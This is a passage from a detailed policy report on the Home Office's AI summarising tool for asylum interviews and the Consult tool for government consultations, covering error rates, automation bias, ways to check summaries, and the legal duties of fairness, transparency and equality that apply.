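On these figures, 54% of decisions met the standard. The Home Office calculated the share as 62%, and the inspectors could not reconcile the two percentages.

The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) also found "significant or fail errors" in 42% of sampled decisions in the year to May 2025, according to ECRE, a European network of refugee organisations. A significant error is a serious weakness or omission in how the caseworker considered the claim. The reviewers may still have thought the outcome correct, so 42% is not the share of outcomes that were wrong.

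The reviewers may also be too lenient about outcomes. The newsletter post *A quick one from me on the stats* calls the 6% figure "unrealistically generous", because 39% of the asylum appeals that the tribunal decided between July and September 2025 succeeded. The comparison is imperfect because people appeal only against refusals and judges can consider new evidence. Tuckett's report gives better reasons for doubt. Of the refusals that Home Office staff withdrew before an appeal hearing in 2024, 74% were incorrect or partly flawed. The department's Chief Casework Team also reviewed 47 decisions to grant asylum in August and September 2025 and found that 37 had too little evidence to support a decision. The team may have chosen riskier cases, but the gap between its result and the 6% figure is large enough to suggest that reviewers also apply different standards.

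These reviews are the main way the department could discover that a caseworker had relied on a bad summary, but they cover few decisions. The Home Office has cut its routine sampling target from 3.5% to 2% of decisions. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check the work of the specialists who carry out the reviews, but in some units they were not doing so. The department's computer system also could not send appeal results back to the units, so a caseworker might never learn that a judge had found a fact they missed. The Home Office expected to finish fixing this by the end of 2025, and it has accepted all three of Tuckett's recommendations, including one on feedback, according to the Electronic Immigration Network.

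ACS did not cause these problems. Only six respondents to the inspectors' survey had used it, and the reviewed decisions predate its national rollout. Inspectors examined 102 case files and found that caseworkers working without it had recorded and assessed relevant facts poorly. A good summary might therefore help a rushed caseworker find a fact they would otherwise miss. But a caseworker who is behind on their targets, and expects about two reviews a year, also has a strong incentive to rely on the summary and skim the transcript.

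### What officials check in consultations

Policy officials can check both the list of themes and the labels on individual answers. For the Scottish consultation, they checked both. Each answer was on the same screen as its labels, so reading the answer was part of checking them. A caseworker using ACS has to compare a short summary with a separate document that may be 50 pages long.

Consult also stores when each answer first appears on the official's screen. This gives the government some evidence of what officials do in practice, which is missing for asylum transcripts. The time between one answer and the next is only a rough measure, since it includes interruptions and can't show whether the official read the text. Makinson and colleagues published the average number of changes officials made in each time band. The last column divides that number by the length of the answers.

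| Time spent on the answer | Average length (words) | Average changes | Changes per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 seconds | 12 | 0.07 | 0.6 |
| 5–10 seconds | 20 | 0.26 | 1.3 |
| 10–20 seconds | 35 | 0.49 | 1.4 |
| 20–30 seconds | 48 | 0.81 | 1.7 |
| 30–40 seconds | 68 | 0.95 | 1.4 |
| 40–60 seconds | 90 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Over a minute | 138 | 1.10 | 0.8 |

Officials made more changes to long answers than to short ones, but the longest answers got about half as many changes per word as those of around 50 words. Long answers often repeat themselves, so they may contain fewer themes per word. Officials may also have been more willing to trust the boxes Consult had ticked when there was a lot to read. A second official could label some of the long answers without seeing Consult's choices, and comparing the two sets of labels would show whether the first official had missed anything.

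Officials have not kept up the full check in routine use. After the Scottish test, the UK government announced that later consultations would go ahead without this check, and the experts on the water review had time to check only a sample. Officials at the Department for Transport must compare the list of themes with a random sample of answers, but they need not check the labels. Reviewers made more than 100,000 checks for the disability benefits consultation, largely because the government was still evaluating Consult. Little public information exists about how much officials checked in most of the other consultations that have used Consult.

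Sampling is a reasonable substitute if officials choose the sample well. In the Scottish test, errors were concentrated in a few themes. On Question 2, officials removed more than a quarter of Consult's labels for theme A, so an official who read 30 of the answers with that label would have expected to find about eight errors. Makinson and colleagues similarly suggest labelling a small batch while officials are still editing the list of themes, so that they can spot a theme that Consult keeps misapplying.

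Missing labels are harder to find this way. On the same question, officials added theme B to 70 answers. To find them, they had to look through every answer that Consult had not labelled B, and Consult had been right to leave the label off most of those.

### Experiments on automation bias

Checking is less effective when people see the machine's answer first. In the experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, described earlier, all five people who labelled an excerpt chose 8% of GPT-4's labels when they had not seen them, and 38% when the software had already highlighted them. If each person had the same chance of choosing each label, independently of the other people, that chance would have been about 60% without the highlighting (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.08) and about 82% with it (0.82⁵ ≈ 0.37). These figures are rough because some labels were more obvious than others, but they suggest that the highlighting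 changed a sizeable minority of each person's choices.

The Department for Transport's tests, described earlier, followed the same pattern, both when researchers edited the AI tool's labels and when one researcher reviewed another's. People may defer to a colleague much as they defer to an AI tool, so a department probably can't solve the problem just by having one official approve another's work.

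All of these tests used short texts and fixed lists of labels. A reviewer who overlooks a theme can still see its name on the screen. ACS does not show the caseworker which facts it has left out, so omissions may be even easier to miss in a summary than in a set of labels. But caseworkers have professional training and a person's safety to consider, so they may be more careful than online workers.

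### Comparing ways to catch errors

The main remedies catch different errors, and some of them test the official rather than the tool.

| Method | Fabrication and distortion | Omission | Can it reveal that an official did not check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links from the summary to the transcript | Yes, if the official follows them | No | Only if the software records their use |
| Random full rereads | Yes, in the cases sampled | Yes, in the cases sampled | Partly, by comparing the decision with the transcript |
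| Seeded errors | Measures how often officials notice them | Measures how often officials notice them | Yes |
| Showing the summary to the applicant | Yes | Yes | No |

Links to the source are the easiest remedy, and would have saved time for the caseworkers in the pilot who complained about missing references. But a link can be wrong, and a summary full of links may look so well supported that people stop following them. Developers could also shade every passage in the on-screen transcript that the summary drew on. A caseworker would then see that the page about the uncle's house was unshaded, though they would still have to read it to find out whether it mattered.

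For a random reread, a second official would read the whole transcript and list the important facts before seeing the summary or the decision. Comparing that list with both documents would show which facts the summary missed and whether the caseworker found them anyway. At 72 minutes each, 200 rereads would take 240 hours. If ACS saves 23 minutes a case, that is about 6% of the time it would save on 10,000 cases. Rereads would give a good estimate of the error rate but would not help applicants outside the sample. The specialists who checked 203 summaries could have provided much of this information if they had also examined the decisions.

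Seeded errors are mistakes that a tester plants to see who notices. Planting them in real asylum cases would be dangerous, because a caseworker might refuse a claim before anyone corrected the summary. The Home Office could instead use a mock case, giving every caseworker the shopkeeper's transcript, half of them with a complete summary and half with one that omits the visit to the uncle's house. If 90% of the first group and 60% of the second mentioned the visit in their decisions, the omission would have influenced nearly a third of the second group. About 30 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a difference that large. Caseworkers who know they are being tested may read more carefully than usual, so the result would probably underestimate the problem.

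The applicant is best placed to notice an omission. Illingworth notes that applicants know what should be in an ACS summary but can't see it. The shopkeeper would need only a few minutes to notice that his summary ended before the militiaman found him, but he might not object if he did not realise that the visit affected whether he could live safely elsewhere in the country. Many applicants would also need a translation, and some would find it painful to go over the account again. Others might add facts they had not mentioned at interview, which the caseworker would have to treat as new evidence rather than as a fault in the summary.

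Consultation teams could use the same methods more easily, because their texts are shorter and mistakes usually do less damage. Officials can already open the responses behind a theme on Consult's dashboard, and they could relabel a random sample without seeing the tool's choices. They could also email respondents the themes assigned to their answers. The woman who supported lower speed limits only if the bus timetable stayed the same could then reply that the label left out her condition. Officials could use these replies to correct individual labels but not to measure accuracy, because organised campaigns could encourage supporters to reply in large numbers.

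## What applicants and respondents are told, and what the law requires

The Home Office does not tell asylum applicants when ACS has summarised their interview or show them the summary. People who respond to consultations can usually find out that a department used AI, though often only when it publishes the results. The UK has no legislation specifically about either practice, so the legal arguments rely on older rules about fairness, evidence, equality and personal data.

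### What the Home Office tells applicants

In April 2026 MPs asked how applicants would learn that AI had contributed to their case. Norris replied on 27 April, and again the next day, that the department did not release details of its processes or tools to claimants, and that AI had not changed this. Turley confirmed in a letter of 7 August, quoted by Illingworth, that applicants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI. That wording does not rule out a general statement, perhaps in a privacy notice, but the shopkeeper could not learn from one whether ACS had summarised his own interview.

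In an earlier freedom of information reply, the Home Office said it would not inform applicants because ACS was an additional aid and the decision-maker still had to review the full transcript.

Applicants can correct the interview record. If the interpreter turned the shopkeeper's "uncle" into "cousin", the shopkeeper could spot the mistake in his copy of the transcript and write to the Home Office. But he would have no copy of the ACS summary, so he would not know if it left out the militiaman's visit to the uncle's house. If ACS had processed the transcript before he wrote, the summary would still say "cousin" unless somebody ran the tool again, and the Home Office does not appear to have explained whether caseworkers do this.

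### What the Home Office has not published

In October 2026, Open Rights Group and Illingworth described what was being disclosed. The Home Office had already given some of its reasons in replies to information requests and MPs' questions.

| Document | State in October 2026 | Home Office's reason |
|---|---|---|
| The ACS prompt | Unpublished | Cyber security and the risk of abuse |
| Data protection impact assessments | Released only with redactions | The tools were at an early stage (July 2025) |
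| Equality impact assessments | Unpublished | Staff were updating them after the pilots |
| Entries in the algorithmic transparency register | None for ACS or APS | Development began before entries became mandatory |
| Details of the model's training data | Refused | The information belongs to the companies that made the model |

According to Norris, the Home Office carried out both kinds of impact assessment before the pilots. The law requires a data protection assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. The regulator recommends publishing the assessment, but the law does not require it. In April 2026 Tapp told MPs that the department had not confirmed whether it would publish one for either tool. The "early stage" reason was already weak for APS in July 2025, when the department made the tool available to all decision-makers.

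The transparency register is a public list of the algorithmic tools that government bodies use. Each entry follows a common format called the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. When Illingworth checked it in October, the Home Office had one entry, for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications by likely complexity. The courts service, the prosecution service and the schools inspectorate had registered summarising tools. DSIT has also published a record for Consult.

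The Home Office told Illingworth's sources that it was completing its records "retrospectively". Its point about timing may explain why it registered neither tool during the pilots. It does not explain the gap since then, because both tools went into national use after government guidance of February 2025 described registration as a requirement for central departments. By October 2026, caseworkers across the country had been using APS for about 15 months.

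An entry in the register would give an applicant's lawyer an official account of what ACS does and how caseworkers should use it. That information is currently scattered across ministers' answers and material obtained through campaigners' requests. The entry would not include what ACS had written about the applicant.

### The March 2026 legal opinion

The most detailed legal criticism of the tools is the opinion by Robin Allen KC, Dee Masters and Joshua Jackson, which Open Rights Group commissioned and published in March 2026. The opinion is advice to a client and is not legally binding. The Home Office did not present its side, and no judge tested the facts. The barristers relied on public information and signed the opinion in February, before the national rollout of ACS.

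The legal opinion's firmest conclusion is that the failure to tell applicants about the tools is likely to be unlawful. Most of its other conclusions are conditional, and describe a "significant risk" of unlawful decisions if caseworkers rely on the summaries. EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office’s use of AI in determining asylum claims* quotes Open Rights Group as saying that the opinion "opens the way" for applicants to bring challenges.

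#### Procedural fairness

Courts hold a procedure to a higher standard when more is at stake for the person, and a wrong asylum decision can return someone to persecution. A fair procedure normally gives people a chance to answer material that may count against them. The barristers say applicants are well placed to correct a summary of their own words. They conclude that applicants have a common law right to see the summary, and to know that the Home Office is using AI in their case and how.

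One case cited for comparison is *Eisai*, which the Court of Appeal decided in 2008. The body that advises the NHS on which drugs to fund had used an economic model to assess a dementia drug, and gave the manufacturer a version the company could read but not run. The court held this was unfair because the company could not properly test a model that had influenced the result.

The comparison only partly helps applicants. The company needed the working model to make its case, but the shopkeeper already has the full transcript, so a summary would give him something new to answer only if it were inaccurate. If it said he had reported the fire to the police, a caseworker might ask why he had no police report, or doubt him because he never mentioned one at screening. He would have to answer for a statement he never made, without knowing where it came from.

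#### Material error of fact

A decision can be unlawful if a factual mistake makes it unfair. In *E v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2004), the Court of Appeal set four conditions. The mistake must have been about an existing fact, such as whether evidence on a particular matter was available. The correct fact must be uncontentious and objectively verifiable. The person affected, or their adviser, must not have caused the mistake. The mistake must have played a material part in the reasoning, though not necessarily a decisive one.

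If the shopkeeper's refusal letter says there is no evidence that the militia looked for him after he moved, he could probably meet all four conditions, because the transcript shows that he described the visit to his uncle's house and he did nothing to cause the omission. If the letter instead mentions the visit and gives reasons for disbelieving him, the argument fails even if the ACS summary left the visit out, because the caseworker knew about the evidence and rejected it.

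The barristers cite the pilot, in which 9% of summaries were faulty, as grounds for concern about errors of this kind. A failure rate can support a challenge to the system, but an individual applicant has to show that a particular mistake affected their decision, which is difficult without seeing the summary.

#### Accuracy and correction of personal data

An interview summary is personal data, and it often describes the applicant's religion, politics, ethnicity or sexual orientation, which the law protects more strongly. Under the UK GDPR, the main data protection law, organisations must handle such data transparently and keep it accurate. People can ask for a copy and have mistakes corrected. The barristers argue that the Home Office breaches these rules if summaries are inaccurate, if it does not explain that it uses the tool, or if it does not let applicants see and correct the summaries.

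The law can also cover omissions. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading", and people have a right to have their data completed if it is incomplete for its purpose. The shopkeeper could argue that a summary of his reasons for fleeing is incomplete without the visit. The Home Office could answer that every summary leaves things out, so he would have to explain why the visit mattered.

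Two of the barristers' points are less certain than they suggest. The law requires reasonable steps to correct inaccurate data, so one bad summary does not necessarily put the Home Office in breach. The rule they cite on notifying people concerns the purposes for which an organisation uses their data. The Home Office could argue that applicants know it uses their interviews to decide their claims, and that it need not name the software.

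The right to a copy is of limited use in practice. The department normally has a month to answer a request, while an applicant has 14 days to appeal against a refusal of asylum. An applicant would have to ask soon after the interview to have the copy in time for an appeal, but nobody has told them the document exists.

The Home Office can withhold data if disclosure would be likely to harm immigration control. Open Rights Group and the campaign group the3million won a court case over an earlier version of this exemption, and the government amended it. The barristers cannot see how showing applicants a summary of their own interview would cause such harm.

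#### The equality duty

The Equality Act 2010 requires public authorities to consider how their policies may affect people with different protected characteristics, such as race, sex or disability. The barristers rely on *Bridges*, a 2020 Court of Appeal case about South Wales Police's use of facial recognition. The court found that the force had breached this duty by not taking reasonable steps to check the software for bias, and the claimant did not have to prove that the software was biased.

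There are reasons to check ACS for this. The barristers cite research suggesting that LLMs are less accurate about cultures that English-language texts rarely describe. Johari makes a similar point about asylum testimony, which is often given through an interpreter by someone whose culture may not be well represented in the model's training data. The ACS pilot was also too small to test fully for differences across every characteristic.

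The barristers say they cannot be satisfied that the Home Office has complied without seeing its equality assessment, but they do not claim to have proved a breach. They also acknowledge that parts of equality law do not apply to immigration. A court could order the department to produce the assessment. The date of any update would matter, because an authority has to consider a policy's effects before adopting it. If staff finished updating the assessment only after the April 2026 launch, the department would have to rely on the version it wrote before the pilots, without their results.

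#### The duty to investigate, and the AI Playbook

Public authorities must also take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know before making a decision. The barristers think this required the Home Office to measure how often each tool was wrong, test whether the tools affected the quality of decisions, check for bias and consider alternatives. They also point out that LLMs can overlook information in the middle of a long text, which a tester should check for in 50-page transcripts. The specialists' checks since April, described earlier, partly address these points for ACS, but they took place after the launch and cover the summaries, not the decisions.

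The AI Playbook for the UK Government tells departments to understand AI's limits, keep meaningful human control, choose the right tool for the job and be open with the public. Its passage on contesting AI-assisted decisions says departments must make the people affected aware of the system and how to challenge it.

Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office confirmed it had not followed the Playbook's principles, and referred to the pilots to explain why. That explanation fits the dates of the pilots, which ended in October and December 2024, before the Playbook came out in February 2025. But it does not account for the national rollouts, which came after the Playbook, in July 2025 and April 2026.

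Ignoring the Playbook is probably not unlawful in itself. Courts can require an authority to follow its own published policy, but the barristers doubt that this rule covers the Playbook as a whole. They expect judges to use the Playbook as a guide to what fairness and reasonableness require. Open Rights Group goes further in its October summary, reporting that the barristers found the failure to follow the Playbook likely to be unlawful, along with the failure to comply with other obligations.

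### If the caseworker decides on the full file

The Home Office's best defence is that ACS is an internal aid. Norris told MPs that decision-makers cannot use it to decide a claim. Officials have always made notes and summaries of long files, and applicants have no general right to approve them. If the caseworker reads the whole transcript and bases the decision on it, the summary resembles a colleague's briefing note.

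The barristers accept much of this. They write that "no issue would arise" over relevant evidence if a caseworker uses the summary but properly considers all the source material. On their current understanding of how the tool is used, they do not think caseworkers have handed their decisions to it. They also accept that using AI can be compatible with the ban on returning people to torture if there are proper safeguards and a person makes the decision.

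They said they could find no clear guidance telling caseworkers to consider all the original material. But they also quoted the information reply in which the Home Office says the decision-maker must review the full transcript, and Norris repeated the rule to MPs soon after the opinion came out. The dispute is now mainly about whether caseworkers follow the rule, which has not been proven. The defence answers some of the arguments much better than others.

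| Argument | What an applicant would need to show | If the caseworker read the whole transcript carefully |
|---|---|---|
| Withholding the summary is unfair | The summary could influence the decision | Weaker, though a first impression might remain |
| Material error of fact | The mistake affected the reasons for refusal | Usually fails |
| Inaccurate personal data | The summary is wrong, misleading or incomplete | Mostly unaffected |
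| Equality duty | The department did not properly consider unequal effects before the rollout | Mostly unaffected |
| Duty to investigate | The department's checks were unreasonably limited | Weaker, because less depends on the summary |

Showing applicants the summary would take time, because many would need a translation and some would dispute harmless wording. Telling them that ACS had summarised their interview would take almost no effort, since the Home Office already sends them the interview record and could add a sentence to the covering letter. The department thinks notice is unnecessary because it regards the tool as only an aid, but that reason does not show that notice would cause any harm.

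### Court rulings up to December 2026

No court appears to have ruled on whether the Home Office's use of ACS or APS is lawful. The closest ruling is the Upper Tribunal judgment on lawyers' use of AI, described earlier, which did not consider what officials must tell applicants. According to Mondaq, the tribunal gave it in November 2025, though it was published later. The tribunal welcomed properly trained lawyers' use of specialist AI for research, but warned that solicitors remain responsible for work they delegate. The Moroccan woman's appeal over the missing country note was still going on when the press reported it.

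The appeal system helps explain why there has been no ruling. When the First-tier Tribunal hears an asylum appeal, the judge decides afresh whether the person needs protection. The shopkeeper's appeal therefore depends on whether the judge believes him, and proving that ACS left something out of the summary would not win it. His lawyer has little reason to spend time on the tool in a short hearing.

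A legal challenge is more likely to come through judicial review of the policy of not telling applicants about the AI tools, or in a case without an ordinary right of appeal. Such challenges could matter more if the government replaces the tribunal's judges with adjudicators, as it has proposed, because the barristers list a robust appeals process among the safeguards that could make the tools lawful.

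### Consultations and the Gunning principles

Nobody's right to protection depends on a consultation response, and the law gives each respondent much less. The Gunning principles come from a 1985 case about Brent council's plans to close and merge schools, and the Supreme Court endorsed them in 2014 in *Moseley v Haringey*. There are four:

- the authority must consult while its proposals are still at a formative stage
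- it must give enough reasons for people to consider the proposals and respond intelligently
- it must allow them adequate time
- it must conscientiously take the responses into account when it makes its decision

These rules also apply when an authority consults voluntarily, as the Court of Appeal held in *Coughlan*, a case about the closure of a home for disabled people.

Conscientious consideration means that the decision-maker understands the substance of what people said and is willing to change course because of it. The decision-maker does not have to agree with the majority, answer every point or read every response. A single response can still matter, even if a count of themes would include it only as one among many. In 2018 the High Court ruled against the Mayor of London's policing office over its decision to close Wimbledon police station, because the office had not conscientiously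 considered a point made by Paul Kohler, a local resident.

### Ministers who rely on summaries

Ministers may rely on summaries that officials write, but they take a legal risk if the summary omits something important. The leading statement of this principle is in an Australian case, *Minister for Aboriginal Affairs v Peko-Wallsend* (1986). A mining company had told the government that a report on a land claim underestimated the effect on its uranium deposit. Officials left this out of their briefing, and the minister granted the land without considering it. The High Court of Australia held the decision invalid. Chief Justice Gibbs explained that a minister who relies entirely on a summary has not considered a material fact that it omits.

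The Court of Appeal in England took a similar approach in 2005, when the National Association of Health Stores challenged a ban on the herbal remedy kava-kava. The government argued that the law should treat a minister as knowing whatever their officials know. The judges rejected this because it would allow ministers to decide matters they knew nothing about. But they upheld the ban because the minister was not legally required to consider the information missing from the briefing.

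Together these cases give a workable test for an AI summary of responses. The minister can rely on it if it includes everything the law requires them to consider and describes each point accurately enough for them to understand it. The court would care more about what is missing and how much it mattered than about whether a person or a model left it out.

### When a theme analysis would be legally inadequate

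A modest F1 score would not by itself make a consultation unlawful. If Consult missed a theme in some answers and wrongly added it to others, the minister could still understand the main arguments. The swap of the two most common themes in one question of the Scottish test would probably not matter either, unless the minister had decided the issue by counting supporters.

An analysis is at greater legal risk when it omits an argument altogether. Suppose a disability charity explains that lower speed limits would make a dialysis bus miss its connection, and suggests a cheap way to avoid this. The tool labels the response "public transport", and the minister reads only that 4% of respondents mentioned public transport. The equality duty requires the minister to consider effects on disabled people, so this omission is much more serious than a wrong percentage. The label would not matter if officials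 had briefed the minister separately on the charity's evidence.

Random checks are a poor safeguard against this kind of failure. An official who reads 120 of 5,000 answers, as in the Department for Transport's example, has a 2.4% chance of seeing any particular one. The Independent Water Commission's approach was safer because its policy experts read each long submission, and these were most likely to contain detailed evidence. The Department for Transport's list of rare "golden insights" serves a similar purpose if the tool finds them and an official reads the list.

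A department would also be vulnerable to legal challenge if software failed to process a batch of responses and nobody noticed, or if officials excluded genuine responses without a good reason. Treating identical campaign letters as one argument is easier to defend, because the minister can consider the argument properly without reading all 13,000 copies.

Courts have not settled whether a department has considered a response that only a model has processed. In the asylum context, the barristers argue that it is not enough for an AI tool to take evidence into account if the decision-maker has not. A department could reply that ministers have long relied on contractors to code responses, and that an accurate summary conveys a response's substance whether a person or a model wrote the summary. This reply is convincing for common arguments, which officials will have seen in their samples. It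 is less convincing for a point made only once, because if the model omits it, no person will have considered it.

### What departments tell respondents

Departments have been more open about using AI in consultations than the Home Office has been about using it in asylum interviews. The Scottish Government explained in its published analysis how it used Consult, the Independent Water Commission disclosed its use of the tool in its summaries, and the Incubator for AI has published code and evaluations. The Department for Transport, however, published an evaluation of its tool but does not appear to have published the tool's transparency record, and the Equality and Human Rights Commission's use of AI became widely known through press coverage.

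Most of these disclosures came after people had responded. The Gunning principles do not clearly require earlier notice, because the information they require is about the proposal, not the method of analysis. Data protection law requires a privacy notice when responses identify people, but whether the notice has to mention AI is debatable, as it is for asylum interviews.

Earlier notice would still be useful. The woman who supported lower speed limits only if the bus timetable stayed the same could have put that condition first if she had known that software would sort her answer into themes. A charity might send its evidence directly to the policy team as well as filling in the form.

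Respondents rarely see the labels on their own answers or the briefing that went to the minister. If they suspect that officials missed an important point, they can apply for judicial review, normally within three months of the decision. The government then has a duty to be candid with the court, and would usually have to disclose what the minister read.
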